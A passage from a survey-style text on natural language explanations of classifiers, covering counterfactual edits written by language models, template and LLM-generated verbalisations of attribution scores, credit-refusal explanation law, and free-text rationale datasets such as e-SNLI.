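A lower minimality value is better, despite the name. A fluency value near 1 means that the words of the original and edited texts are about equally easy for a language model to predict. Fluency matters because of the problem with leftover words. In *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples*, Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2023) criticize LIME and other methods that drop words at random for the same problem.

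The review about the dull plot has ten words, and all four of these edits are good English:

| Edited review | Minimality | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plot is dull, but the acting is bad | 0.1 | −4 | Negative |
| The plot is dull, but the acting is not | 0.1 | −1 | Negative |
| The plot is dull, but the acting is not great | 0.1 | 1 | Positive |
| The plot is dull, and the acting is poor | 0.3 | −1 | Negative |

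The criteria do not favour deleting "not" over deleting "bad", because both edits are equally small. To a person, though, deleting "not" makes the review condemn the acting, while deleting "bad" leaves it saying that the acting is not dull, which is about as favourable as before.

An edit can explain a classifier's decision without changing what the text means to people. Ross and colleagues compared MiCE with human editors who had rewritten 76 film reviews to reverse their sentiment. People changed 14.9% of the words and MiCE changed 17.9%, but MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that people had changed. This low overlap is not a flaw in MiCE, since the human editors were not trying to explain the classifier.

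People don't always prefer the smallest edit. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) ran a pilot study with 20 crowdworkers, who preferred the closest edit in only 63.81% of cases. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared a wider set of standard measures with people's ratings on three datasets and found mostly weak correlations.

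### When a model writes its own edits

If the classifier is a language model, users can ask it how the input would have to change for it to give a different answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether the edits that models propose do change their answers and are as small as possible. Ordinary text allows too many edits to try them all and find the smallest one that works, so the researchers wrote descriptions of people and houses that varied in only two to four facts, such as age and education. Seven language models predicted whether a person earned over $50,000, whether a house cost over $1,500,000, or whether a patient had heart disease.

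Each task had between 1,600 and 1,936 possible descriptions, and every model classified all of them. This showed exactly which descriptions would change its answer, much as checking all 16 combinations of words does for the example classifier. The researchers could then calculate how much larger an edit was than necessary:

excess distance = (distance to the model's edit) − (distance to the nearest description with the other class)

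On this scale, 1 is the distance between the two most different descriptions in the dataset. Each model wrote edits in response to two requests, one for an edit and one for the smallest possible edit.

| Result | Any edit | Smallest edit |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that changed the answer, income task, average of all models | 97.1% | 36.3% |
| Edits that were the smallest possible, average of all models and tasks | 2.9% | 14.9% |
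| Excess distance of o3's successful edits: income, houses, heart disease | 0.16, 0.42, 0.50 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 |

When the models could choose any edit, their edits usually changed the answer as intended but were much larger than necessary. For example, when o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1,500,000, it chose the largest house the task allowed in 46% of cases. o3 would classify that house as expensive, but the edit reveals almost nothing about the point at which its answer changes. When the models were asked for the smallest edit, most edits were too small to change the answer, which made them false explanations. A patient might hear that slightly lower blood pressure would have made the model predict no heart disease, when its prediction would have been the same.

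Mayne and colleagues found that unstable answers did not explain this trade-off. When they reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its failed edits failed every time. Poor arithmetic did not explain it either, at least for the reasoning models, since o3 always identified the nearest of four descriptions. But in 30 chains of thought (the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer), a DeepSeek model never tried to predict its own decision and wrote as if the task were about some other model. Instructions to predict its own answers raised the share of successful edits only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

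The edited text has to be given to the model in a new conversation, because the earlier request for the edit can influence the answer. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, asked models to rewrite maths problems so that the model's answer would change to a specified one. None of Mistral Small's rewritten problems produced the specified answer in a new conversation, but 86% did when the request was still in the conversation. Keeping the request in the conversation can also lower the success rate, which fell from 92% to 54% for a DeepSeek model's edits to one-sentence film reviews.

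Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models on ordinary text. Larger models did much better. On film reviews, edits by a Llama model with 1 billion parameters changed its answer 4.2% of the time on average, compared with 89.3% for one with 70 billion. When models first listed the words behind their decision and then changed only those, the edits were usually smaller and agreed better with human rationales. For the three largest Qwen models, however, these edits changed the answer less often than edits from a plain request.

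These results don't settle whether the trade-off persists in ordinary text, because Kalyvas and colleagues measured only how close each edit was to the original, and the smallest edit that would have worked is unknown. *Macro* (2026) attributes the trade-off to methods that rely on prompts alone. In its experiments, training models to prefer edits that were both successful and small raised the success rate by 12.55% and made the edits slightly smaller.

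Models still seem to have little special knowledge of their own behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models how they would act in specific test situations. These predictions had a correlation of only 0.24 with what the models did, compared with 0.28 when the same models predicted the behaviour of AI agents in general. Training can help, at least with narrower questions. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their behaviour, and the models improved substantially on new cases.

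*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) lets a model send the altered question to a fresh copy of itself and see the answer. The model can then check whether an edit changes the decision without relying on its self-knowledge.

### Checking what an edit shows

The main advantage of this format is that anyone who can run the classifier can check whether an edit changes the class. Researchers also use such edits to test prose explanations. But each check covers only the original and edited inputs, so it doesn't show what the classifier does with others.

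A fluent rewrite may also mislead readers about which edit changed the decision. "The plot is dull, and the acting is poor" reads like a natural negative version of the original, and most readers would conclude that "poor" made the decision negative. But the classifier ignores that word, and "The plot is dull, and the acting is superb" also scores −1.

One remedy is to make each change separately. Replacing "but" with "and" leaves the score at 1, so that change was irrelevant. Either deleting "not" or replacing "bad" with "poor" is enough alone to make the review negative, so the rewrite was larger than necessary. Ross and colleagues suggest a strict standard, under which an edit is minimal only if no part of it would have been enough, but their search requires too much computation to guarantee this. In one of their examples, MiCE changed the classification of a discussion post from politics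 and religion to science by replacing "cult" with "space" and "raid" with "discovery". The reader can't tell whether the first replacement would have been enough.

Karvonen and colleagues treat edits as controlled experiments. In one case, a language model gave a wrong description of what a piece of code did in 26 of 30 attempts. After they renamed two of the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30 attempts. The repetitions matter because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. When building their test set, they filtered out edits that changed several things at once.

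Edits that fail to change the class can be as informative as those that succeed. Replacing "bad" with "great" in the review about the dull plot gives "the acting is not great", and the class stays positive. That result would alert a reader to the classifier's defect, but MiCE and iFlip would discard it because they look only for edits that change the class.

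## Sentences generated from rules, scores and internal features

A verbalised explanation is a sentence that a program generates from material computed beforehand, such as a rule, a set of attribution scores, or features inside a neural network. Readers have to work out what an edited review shows about the classifier, but a sentence can state it directly, as in "The review is positive mainly because of the word 'not'." The program uses only this material, not the classifier itself. If the scores are misleading, the sentence will be too, and the wording can introduce further errors.

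The program first has to choose what to mention and then put it into words. Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2022), in *Saliency Map Verbalization*, separate these two steps when they turn attribution scores into prose. They call a text explainer-faithful if it reports the scores correctly, whether or not the scores describe the classifier correctly. To measure how much of the scores a text includes, they use

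coverage = (total size of the scores of the words mentioned) / (total size of all scores),

where size ignores plus and minus signs. In the review "The plot is dull, but the acting is not bad", the Shapley values are +2.5 for "not", −1 for "dull" and −0.5 for "bad", so their total size is 4. A sentence that mentions only "not" has a coverage of 62.5%, and adding "dull" raises this to 87.5%. Feldhus and colleagues don't aim for 100%, because a sentence about every word would overwhelm readers. But someone who reads only about "not" won't learn that two other words counted against the review.

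The source material limits what a generated sentence can convey, however well it is written. A sentence based only on the Shapley values can't explain that "not" matters because it occurs with "bad". A sentence based on the rule for this review can explain this, but it will leave out "dull".

### Templates

A template is a fixed sentence with gaps. For instance, "The word __ counted most, and it counted __ the predicted class" can be filled in as "The word 'not' counted most, and it counted for the predicted class". Once a developer has checked the template, a program can use it to report any set of scores correctly.

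An error in a template's wording appears in every explanation generated from it. A developer might put rules into the template "The class is __ because the review contains __". For the review "The film is not great", the true rule "if 'not' and 'great', then positive" would become "The class is positive because the review contains 'not' and 'great'". This sentence presents the rule's condition as a cause, although "not" added nothing to the score.

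Forrest, Sripada and colleagues (2018), in *Towards making NLG [natural language generation] a voice for interpretable Machine Learning*, tested whether people understand scores better as sentences. They trained a neural network on German loan records and used LIME to score nine facts about one applicant. The network had refused this applicant, although the records listed them as a good risk. Sixteen people saw the scores in a table, with entries such as −0.4091315961509456 for a current account in debit. Another 23 saw a text that a template-based program had generated from the same scores.

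| Measure | Table | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| How well people felt they understood the decision (1 to 5) | 3.63 | 4.35 |
| Correct choices when picking the facts that favoured credit | 90% | 64% |
| Correct choices when picking the facts that counted against it | 93% | 83% |
| Agreement that the decision was close (1 to 5, where 1 is correct) | 2.00 | 1.30 |
| Trust in a decision with this explanation (1 to 5) | 4.06 | 4.35 |

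The differences in the first two rows and the second-last row were statistically significant. People who read the prose felt they understood more but were worse at identifying what had helped the applicant. One possible reason is that the text listed all four favourable facts in its last sentence, as minor influences, while the table had a signed number next to every fact.

The prose readers were better at recognising that the decision was not close, but the prose gave them the total influence on each side, "81.0% to refuse credit, versus 19.0% to give credit". Readers of the table had to add up the numbers themselves. Forrest and colleagues wanted the two versions to differ only in presentation, but the prose also included these totals. Their result therefore does not show that prose itself helps people judge how close a decision was.

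Readers can also easily mistake the percentages for the classifier's confidence. For the review about the dull plot, the Shapley values would give 62.5% in favour of the positive class and the deletion scores (+5, +2 and −1) would give 87.5%, but the classifier's probability is 73.1% in both cases.

The experiment covered one decision and 39 people, 35 of whom had a university degree, so it is weak evidence about the general public. Forrest and colleagues also thought their text should have mentioned only the important facts.

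### Models trained on expert descriptions

A data-to-text model learns to describe data from examples, so nobody has to write templates. Burton, Al Moubayed and Enshaei (2023) collected such examples for *Natural Language Explanations for Machine Learning Classification Decisions* by asking eight computer science experts to write summaries of charts of attribution scores. The scores came from ten types of classifier and 40 datasets. Only 469 of the 700 summaries were accurate and answered the guiding questions given to the experts, which suggests that describing these charts is hard even for people who understand the scores.

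Burton and colleagues trained two small language models, BART and T5, on 328 of the accurate summaries. Before training, they replaced feature and class names with placeholders such as F4 and C2 so that what the models learned from one dataset would carry over to others. A program put the real names back afterwards. The placeholders should also prevent some embellishment, because a model given "F4" instead of "age" can't add outside information about young borrowers.

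The texts were fluent but often wrong. Burton and colleagues checked the explanations that eight versions of BART wrote for 30 cases, and found that between 25% and 42% of the sentences contained an error or made no sense. Sentences about the predicted class and its probability had error rates of 6% to 15%, and those about the most influential features had error rates of 3% to 22%. Sentences that referred to a group of features without naming them all, for example as "all the remaining features", had error rates of 49% to 91%. In one case, a classifier predicted that an employee would leave a company. BART wrote that all the remaining features counted against this prediction, although at least four supported it.

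To write such a sentence correctly, a model has to keep track of every feature it hasn't mentioned. When Burton and colleagues trained the models to answer direct questions about scores, T5 was right 91% of the time overall, but only 73% when it had to name the least important features. An ordinary program can sort the scores and fill a template without making this kind of mistake.

### Rewriting by a language model

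General-purpose language models can describe scores without any training examples. Feldhus and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a text with a score in brackets after each word, as in "definitely (0.75) a (0.14) girl (-0.31) movie (0.15)", and instructions to explain the classification. The scores came from integrated gradients, and the classifiers were neural networks that sorted film reviews by sentiment and news articles by topic. For comparison, the researchers also wrote a program that looks for words and phrases with high scores and inserts them into templates. Ten people with a background in computational linguistics rated the explanations from 1 to 7:

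| Rating | Heat map | Template | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, helpfulness | 4.73 | 4.46 | 5.80 |
| Film reviews, ease of understanding | 4.35 | 4.67 | 5.88 |
| News, helpfulness | 5.26 | 4.65 | 5.63 |
| News, ease of understanding | 5.02 | 4.90 | 5.77 |

GPT-3.5's texts received the highest ratings throughout, but they did not always help people predict the classifier's output and were less accurate than the templates. For one film review, GPT-3.5 changed "good premise" to "bad premise". For a business article, it presented "group" and "growth" as important, probably because both words sound related to business, but they had some of the lowest scores.

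GPT-3.5 interpreted negative scores correctly in all of the news explanations but in only 72.5% of those for film reviews. The confusion seems to have come from the word "negative", which was also the name of a class. A negative score meant that a word counted against the predicted class, whatever that class was. For instance, the example classifier labels "The acting is great and the plot is bad" negative, and "great" has a score of −2 because it counted against that prediction. A writer who takes "negative" to mean "supports the negative class" would give "great" as a reason for the decision.

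In a questionnaire, eight of the participants rated associations and context 4.50 out of 5 for usefulness, and summaries of the input 4.75. Neither comes from the scores, so these additions are the hardest parts of the text to check.

For example, a template can turn the Shapley values for the review about the dull plot into "'Not' counted most and supported the positive class, while 'dull' and 'bad' counted against it". A more fluent writer might put, "The reviewer calls the acting 'not bad', which is praise, and this outweighs the dull plot." The second version is easier to read, but the scores contain nothing about praise, and "not" and "bad" have opposite signs. The claim about praise is close to the truth, because the classifier does add 5 points for the pair. But the writer inferred it from knowing English, and would have written the same about a classifier without that term.

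For "The film is not great", a writer who relies on their knowledge of English may also explain that the review is positive despite the mild criticism in "not great". This wrongly suggests that the negation affected the classifier's output. A template that includes every word would instead report that "not" has a Shapley value of 0.

### Lists and narratives

Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, argue that a list of features is not enough because it identifies what influenced a prediction but leaves readers to work out why. Drawing on linguistics and the social sciences, they recommend narratives, which have a continuous structure, explicit causes and effects, fluent language and a varied vocabulary. In their example, a classifier rated a loan applicant as a good credit risk. The list gives each feature's rank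 and SHAP value (an estimate of its Shapley value). In the narrative, the applicant's age "acts as the strongest counterweight" to the size of the loan.

To distinguish narratives from lists automatically, Cedro and Martens propose seven measures based on perplexity, which is how hard a language model finds it to predict a text. They expect shuffled sentences to raise the perplexity of a narrative more than that of a list, because the order of a list matters less. They also calculate the perplexity of the first sentence, then of the first two, and so on, and fit this curve:

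perplexity after x sentences = A × rˣ + C

A smaller r means that the text becomes predictable sooner. In the table, D is the share of two-word sequences that are distinct.

| Measure | Formula | Better | Narrative | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous structure rate | (shuffled perplexity − original) / original | Higher | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Fluency-diversity rate | D² / ln(perplexity) | Higher | 0.31 | 0.25 |
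| Context progression rate, adjusted for diversity | r / D² | Lower | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| The same, adjusted for connectives | r / (share of connectives)² | Lower | 16.55 | 25.10 |
| The same, adjusted for cause and effect | r / (share of causal markers)² | Lower | 222.57 | Undefined |
| The same, adjusted for vocabulary | r / (share of different words)² | Lower | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| The same, adjusted for verbs | r / (share of verbs)² | Lower | 13.87 | 17.58 |

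The list has no result for cause and effect because it contains no phrase such as "as a result", so calculating one would mean dividing by zero. Cedro and Martens compared seven ways of generating explanations on six datasets. Multi-sentence texts by GPT-4.1 generally scored better on these measures than templates did.

All seven measures assess only the text, not whether it matches the scores. Five of them also depend heavily on word counts. In the worked example, r is 0.15 for the narrative and 0.13 for the list, so the list is slightly better on r and the narrative gets better results only because of the divisors. Cedro and Martens criticise older statistics because a paragraph of nonsense can do well on them. Their own example of such a paragraph includes "the outcome is what it is, because the model made a prediction". Its fluency-diversity rate, calculated from the figures they report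 (D = 0.94, perplexity = 17.37), is 0.94² / ln(17.37) = 0.31, the same as for the real narrative. They did not test whether people understand a decision better when its explanation does better on the measures.

A greater concern is that narratives may add causes that the scores do not contain. An attribution score gives the direction and size of a feature's effect but not the reason for it. When a method called XAIstories was used to explain the loan decision, GPT-4.1 generated the statement that the large loan "may signal confidence in repayment ability", a reason that does not appear in the scores.

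XAIstories also got the direction of two features' effects wrong. According to Cedro and Martens's own narrative, positive SHAP values push this decision towards bad risk. The loan size (+0.13) therefore counted against the applicant, and being 22 years old (−0.12) counted in her favour. XAIstories presented the loan as the main support for the decision and her age as a possible concern. It was still, on average, one of the two best methods on the new measures.

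The template in the same comparison was also misleading. It reported a prediction of good credit risk and then said the loan had "a positive influence on the prediction", which most readers would take as support for that prediction. But a developer can fix this in all future explanations by rewording one sentence, whereas a language model may make a different mistake each time.

Even Cedro and Martens's own narrative, which has the signs right, includes an invented sequence in which the classifier starts with the size of the loan and then turns to the other features. The classifier was a random forest, and SHAP values have no order in time. An explanation can connect the features without such a sequence. For example, "The size of the loan counted against the applicant, but her age, housing, sex and reason for borrowing together outweighed it" uses only the signs and sizes of the scores. However,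 Cedro and Martens's rules for generating narratives require "underlying cause-effect mechanisms", and a language model that receives only scores may well make them up.

### Naming what an image classifier detects

A program that explains a text classifier can quote words from the input, but one that explains an image classifier has to find words for whatever influenced the decision, because pixels and neurons have no names. A caption of the image is not enough, because it may describe things that the classifier ignored.

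Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024), in *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, start from the network's neurons:

1. An attribution method picks the ten neurons that contributed most to the predicted class.
2. A captioning program describes what each neuron detects, based on the training images that activate it most.
3. Another program records where in the image each neuron was active, such as "top-left corner".
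4. GPT-4 turns this record into a paragraph.

For a photograph classified as "lakeside", the explanation mentions water in the lower half and "volcanoes and mountains" in the upper half. GPT-4 worked from the record instead of the photograph, which limited what it could add.

To test faithfulness, researchers asked people to read an explanation and pick up to five neurons from a list that described each one. The researchers then switched off those neurons and ran the classifier again. The predicted class changed in 66% of cases, compared with about 20% for explanations from two earlier methods that do not use the classifier's neurons. This is good evidence that the new explanations direct readers to neurons that affect the prediction. However, these explanations used the same neuron descriptions as the list, so their readers had an easier task than readers of the earlier methods' explanations.

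The test also can't show that the descriptions are right. Switching off the neuron described as "volcanoes" may change the predicted class even if the neuron responds to any triangular shape. Huang and colleagues had found many errors in such descriptions of a language model's neurons. GPT-4's final rewriting was fairly reliable by comparison. Annotators found invented content in 8% of the texts and omissions in 44%, though GPT-4 had been told to summarise.

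*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) introduced a newer method, TEXTER, which looks for a description of several neurons together. It uses integrated gradients to find the six internal features that contributed most to the prediction, and generates an artificial image that activates them strongly. It then uses CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same way, to compare this "concept image" with about 130 short phrases, and returns the closest ones.

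In one example, a classifier correctly recognises a cat in a photograph that also shows cushions. An earlier method, Text-To-Concept, compares the classifier's features for the whole photograph with candidate phrases and returns "cushions", while TEXTER returns "whisker spots". According to Yamauchi and colleagues, "cushions" correctly describes the photograph but is the wrong explanation, because the cushions did not drive the prediction.

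TEXTER depends on the concept image preserving what mattered to the classifier. With a vision transformer, a widely used type of network, the images at first failed to do this, and the classifier assigned only 11% of them to the original class. This rose to 99% after Yamauchi and colleagues added a sparse autoencoder, a small network that separates mixed features into clearer ones.

The evidence for the phrases is weaker. In the main comparison, Yamauchi and colleagues scored every method by how well its phrases matched TEXTER's concept images, which favours TEXTER. The phrases also come from language models that are given the predicted class, and 100 of the 130 are general descriptions of that class. If a classifier recognised cats by a watermark in the training photographs, the 130 phrases might not mention it, and TEXTER would then return the closest available phrase, possibly "whisker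 spots".

A phrase can also describe something that isn't in the picture. When a classifier mistook a water snake for a stick insect, TEXTER returned "slender antennae". Yamauchi and colleagues think the classifier misread twig-like shapes in the background as parts of an insect. A reader who didn't know the animal was a snake would probably conclude that the photograph showed antennae.

### Reasons for refusing credit

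US law regulates the content of one kind of verbalised explanation. Section 1002.9 of Regulation B, a federal rule on lending, requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit and to include the principal ones. A lender cannot simply write that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The sample letter in Appendix C of the regulation has a part headed "Principal Reason(s)".

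The regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), sets out how to choose and word the reasons in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored, even if their connection with creditworthiness is unclear, as with "age of automobile". The regulation does not require a specific number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help. Lenders do not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so they may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

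The commentary accepts various ways of selecting the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants, and report the largest shortfalls. These methods can give different reasons. Suppose that the example classifier "refuses" the review "The film is dull", that all 16 combinations of its four words are equally common, and that a score of 1 counts as just passing:

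| Factor | Points for this review | Shortfall against those who just passed | Shortfall against everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" with "bad" | 0 | 1.67 | 1.25 |
| "great" | 0 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| "dull" | −1 | None | 0.50 |
| "bad" | 0 | None | None |

"Dull" is the only word that lowered the score, but the first method does not count it as a reason because every review that barely passed also contains it. Under both methods, the two largest shortfalls come from missing words, which highlighting could not show. The permitted wording can also hide that a word is missing. If a letter gave "use of the word 'great'" as a reason, in the style of "length of residence", the reader would have to guess whether the review should have contained the word.

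European law requires a company to explain more about how it used the data. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer in Austria a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that EU data protection law requires, and another court asked the CJEU what the firm had to do to comply.

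According to the court's press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to explain how far different data would have changed the result. For "The film is dull", such an explanation could put a counterfactual edit into a sentence by saying that the word "great" would have raised the score from −1 to 1 and made the review positive.

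If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests. National law is not allowed to impose a blanket ban on disclosure in such cases.

The American and European requirements both concern what the lender actually did, so a plausible reason is not enough. Suppose a classifier scores an applicant's age but has no data on credit history. A language model asked to explain the refusal might write that young people have had little time to build a credit history. A lender that sent this as the reason would be citing a factor the classifier never scored.

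## Free-form explanations and how models produce them

Free-form explanations are written in prose that is not limited to the words of the input or to a template. Wiegreffe and Marasović call them free-text explanations, and Mendez Guzman, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2024) call them abstractive rationales in *From outputs to insights*.

Free-form prose can bring in background knowledge, unlike a sentence built from attribution scores. Wiegreffe and Marasović give the example of two contradictory sentences, one about a race dog running on a track and the other about a race dog running around his yard. A highlight can mark "track" and "yard". The prose explanation, "A race track is not usually in someone's yard", also relates the two words through a fact that appears in neither sentence.

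Prose can also describe missing evidence and doubt. "The film is short" scores exactly 0, so someone could write, "The review contains none of the words that count, so there was no evidence either way and the classifier defaulted to negative." A rule can test for an absent word and a template can report a probability, but only if a developer planned for it.

For "The film is not great", a writer could state the example classifier's defect directly: "The classifier counts 'great' as praise and has no term that lets 'not' cancel it, although English speakers would read the sentence as criticism." But only a writer who knows the scoring table could write this truthfully. Free-form text can include such information but doesn't guarantee it, so whether an explanation is accurate depends largely on how it is produced.

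### Bird pictures

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, built an early system that explained how it classified birds. They wanted each sentence to be true of the picture and specific to the species. A caption about a large bird with a white neck and a black back may be accurate, but it fits both a western grebe and a Laysan albatross. A definition of the species is specific, but it may list features that the picture doesn't show. A good explanation for the grebe mentions its red eye, which is visible and distinguishes it from the albatross.

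The researchers used 11,788 photographs of 200 North American species, with five descriptive sentences for each photograph. Their model received the predicted species and image features from a bird classifier, and training minimised

loss = (error in predicting the words of the human sentences) − λ × p(correct species, given only the generated sentence)

The first term keeps the text close to what people wrote about the picture. For the second term, another network estimates how likely each species is from the generated sentence alone. The number λ sets the weight of the second term.

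The sentences did become more specific. When Hendricks and colleagues compared each generated sentence with the human sentences for all 200 species, the correct species ranked 13th on average, against 24th for ordinary captions. Two experienced bird watchers then ranked the sentences from five models for 91 pictures. They slightly preferred the full model, which had the best average rank at 2.78, compared with 2.92 for definitions and 3.11 for captions.

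The people who wrote the training sentences were describing birds, not explaining a classification. The system put the species and the word "because" in front of the generated text. Hendricks and colleagues distinguish introspection, which explains how a model arrived at its output, from justification, which shows that the visible evidence is compatible with the output. They say openly that they chose justification, because it may be more useful to non-experts.

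A model that is given the predicted species can also add false details to its explanation. Given a photograph of a cliff swallow and the label "painted bunting", the model mentioned colours that were not in the photograph. *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018) added a check that extracts descriptive phrases from the explanation and tests whether each one matches the image. This can catch invented features, but it can't detect when an explanation mentions a real feature that the classifier ignored.

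### A dataset of human explanations

In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected sentences that people wrote as explanations. They started from about 570,000 pairs of sentences, each classified by whether the first sentence implies the second (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). One pair classified as a contradiction is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". The explanation reads, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

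The 6,325 crowdworkers saw the correct class along with the sentences. They first highlighted the words they considered essential, then wrote an explanation that used at least half of those words. For neutral pairs, they could highlight words only in the second sentence, because the unsupported information appears there. The website rejected explanations that copied either sentence or had fewer than three words.

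Camburu and colleagues found errors in 9.6% of a sample of 1,000 explanations. The rate was 19.6% for entailment, where workers often gave only one of several necessary points. *NILE* (2020) describes a later system trained on about 532,000 examples from this dataset, excluding those whose explanations repeated a whole input sentence.

Explanations were harder to guess than classes. A network that saw only the second sentence of each pair got the class right for 66 of 100 pairs, because words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" are common in contradictions, but it explained only about 7 correctly. A wrong explanation can therefore suggest that a model used a shortcut, but a correct one is weaker evidence that it didn't, because a model that writes well could choose a class by the same shortcut and still explain it correctly.

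### Three arrangements

Sun gives formulas for three ways of combining the decision with the explanation. In them, x is the input, y is the class and z is the explanation. The symbol ~ means that a model draws the left side from the probabilities on the right, and | means "given".

Predict, then explain: y ~ p(y | x), then z ~ p(z | x, y)

Explain, then predict: z ~ p(z | x), then y ~ p(y | x, z)

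Both together: (y, z) ~ p(y, z | x)

If the model predicts the class before it writes the explanation, the explanation cannot have influenced the prediction. The connection between the two is weakest when the explainer knows nothing about the classifier except the class it predicted. Mylonas, Stylianou and colleagues built such a system in *A Multi-Task Text Classification Pipeline with Natural Language Explanations for Greek Tweets*. One network labels a tweet, and a second uses the tweet and the label to write a reason. The second network was trained on explanations that a Greek language model had written for given labels. Fifteen people rated how convincing the results were, with averages of 7.1 out of 10 for sentiment and 8.2 for offensive language. But any two classifiers that give a tweet the same label will get the same explanation for it, even if they work very differently.

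In Camburu and colleagues' first model, the explainer is more closely connected to the classifier because it also receives the internal features from which the classifier computes the class. However, nothing forces the explainer to use those features as the classifier did. A language model asked to classify a review and then give its reasons also predicts first, with the same model in both roles. If the user asks a different language model for the reasons, the label is again the only connection between classifier and explainer.

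When the explanation comes first, it can influence the class, but in Sun's formula the model also receives the input and may not use the explanation. In another experiment, Camburu and colleagues prevented this by predicting the class from the explanation alone, y ~ p(y | z). This was feasible because most human explanations in the dataset reveal the class. A network given only those explanations predicted the correct class for 96.8% of them. Exceptions include "A woman is a person", which can explain both why "A woman is in the park" implies "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park".

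Predicting the class from the explanation alone lowered accuracy from 84.0% to 81.7%, while the share of correct explanations rose from 34.7% to 64.3%. Other differences between the models contributed to that rise. The second model had an added attention component, without which the share was 49.8%, and the researchers had chosen the first model's settings for the accuracy of its classes, not the quality of its explanations. They argue that when the second model predicts the correct class, it is more likely to do so for the right reasons. This is true of the final step, which receives only the explanation. But the network that writes the explanation receives the whole input, so it could determine the class first and then produce a sentence that signals it, much as a selector can signal a class through the words it highlights.

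Chain of thought has the same formula as explaining first, with the reasoning text in place of z. The model still sees the input when it answers. Sun points out that researchers introduced chain of thought mainly to improve answers. Experiments show that both this reasoning and explanations written after the answer can mislead readers about what produced the answer.

In the third arrangement, known as self-rationalisation, one model generates the class and the explanation as a single text. By the rules of probability,

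p(y, z | x) = p(y | x) × p(z | x, y)

so a model that writes the class first is still predicting and then explaining. What connects the two is that they come from the same network, whose training on explanations also changes how it classifies. Sun reports that this can make answers and explanations more consistent. A consistent explanation can still be unfaithful, though.

### Learning what people would say

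Camburu and colleagues trained their first model to minimise

loss = 0.6 × (error in the class) + 0.4 × (error in the words of the explanation)

The second error is small when the model gives a high probability to the annotator's words, regardless of how the model arrived at the class. Training therefore teaches the model what a person would write about this input and class, and the explanation is faithful only if the model happens to decide for the same reasons as the person.

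A model's explanations can resemble human ones in wording and still be wrong. On BLEU, which measures overlap in wording, the model's explanations scored 22.4 against human ones, nearly the same as the 22.5 that one annotator's explanations scored against those of two others. Yet only about a third of the model's explanations were correct.

The problem is worst when the classifier is wrong. Annotators explain the correct class, so they would explain why the review "The film is not great" is negative. If the classifier predicts "positive", the explainer has to justify that class, using what it learned from explanations of reviews that really were positive. It might produce "The reviewer thinks highly of the film", which hides the error from a reader who hasn't seen the review.

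People also give different reasons for the same correct class. *LITEX* (2025) sorts explanations from e-SNLI into eight kinds of reasoning. Six rely on the text, such as similar or opposite meanings, logical conflict, and information that the first sentence doesn't mention. The other two rely on world knowledge, one on everyday facts and the other on social norms and typical causes. Of 1,002 sentence pairs with three human explanations each, 61.2% received more than one kind of explanation, as did 78% of the entailment pairs.

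In one case, two annotators highlighted the same words, "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One wrote that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. Both reasons support the class, but training on such data doesn't teach a model which of them, if either, matches its own decision. A reader can find the generated reason valid and still not know whether it matches the model's decision.

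### Matching a separate classifier

Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira (2026), in *WeNLEX*, try to train an explainer on the classifier's behaviour instead. They point out that human explanations for a classifier's mistakes would have to be collected anew for each classifier, because each makes different ones. Their method, WeNLEX, can explain an existing classifier that looks for several conditions in chest X-rays. It works as follows:

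1. The explainer receives the classifier's internal features, its predictions and the name of one diagnosis, and produces a numerical representation of a sentence.
2. An image generator turns this representation into an artificial X-ray.
3. The classifier processes the artificial X-ray. Training brings its internal features closer to those for the real X-ray, and its diagnosis closer to the original one.
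4. A further term in the loss keeps the sentences, as a group, similar to a small collection by clinicians, with as few as five per diagnosis.

Another component then turns the representation into words. If a sentence leaves out a finding that mattered to the classifier, the artificial X-ray should lack it too, and the classifier's features should differ. Matching these features is a more relevant target than matching an annotator's wording. However, the image generator learns together with the explainer, so the two could in principle develop a code that carries more information than a reader can find in the sentence.

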